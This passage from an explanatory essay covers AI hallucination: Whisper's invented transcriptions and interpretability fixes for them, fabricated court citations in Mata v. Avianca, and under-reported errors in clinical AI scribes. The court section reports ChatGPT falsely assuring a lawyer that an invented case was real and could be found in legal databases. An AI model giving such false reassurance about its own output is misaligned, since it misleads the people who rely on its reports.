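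The fault may also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts Whisper produced. These models may not have inherited the fault to the same extent, though. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

Looking inside the network has helped engineers reduce these inventions. Aparin and colleagues found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that distinguish invented text. They adjusted that activity and cut the rate of inventions for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* changes particular attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions, and reduces inventions on audio without speech by more than 80%.

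These are among the best practical results from research on network internals, but they came years after people started using the model. Engineers can also use simpler remedies, such as skipping silent stretches of a recording. Another, which *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* proposes, is to check the transcript against a list of the phrases Whisper most often invents and delete any matches.

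### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have also submitted generated text without checking it, but their errors are easier to expose. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined two of the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a cited case was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and that the other cases were in well-known legal databases. Asking the model to account for its output gave false reassurance. A search of those databases would have settled the question in minutes. An attribution could have shown which words of the request influenced the invented citation, but not whether the case existed.

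If the model cites a real decision but misstates what the court held, a search won't catch the error, and someone has to read the decision. Lawyers don't always search, even though it is easy. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases worldwide involving invented material.

Courts have an advantage over hospitals because the opposing side has a good reason to check the text. No opposing side checks a clinical note. The patient may never read it, and the next doctor will probably treat it as a record of what happened.

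### Errors that nobody reports

Court filings are mostly public, so outsiders can find and count invented citations, although they miss the ones nobody checked. Medical notes are confidential, and companies hold much of the data about errors. Nabla wrote in 2024 that it had processed 9 million visits and that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. But users can report only the errors they notice, and plausible invented details are easy to miss.

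Studies of scribes in everyday use have a similar weakness. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) themselves. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of those they evaluated. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and these clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. According to the paper, independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary.

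Hospitals may also lack a routine way to collect reports of errors. The inspector general for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) has recommended that the department's health service add AI risks to its patient safety programs and train staff to recognize and report AI-related events.

Widespread use without explanations therefore doesn't show that scribes are safe. Error counts from drafts don't show how many patients were harmed either, because clinicians may correct a draft before signing it. Fox and colleagues didn't measure which errors clinicians would have caught. To find out, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits, which is possible only where someone has kept the recordings.
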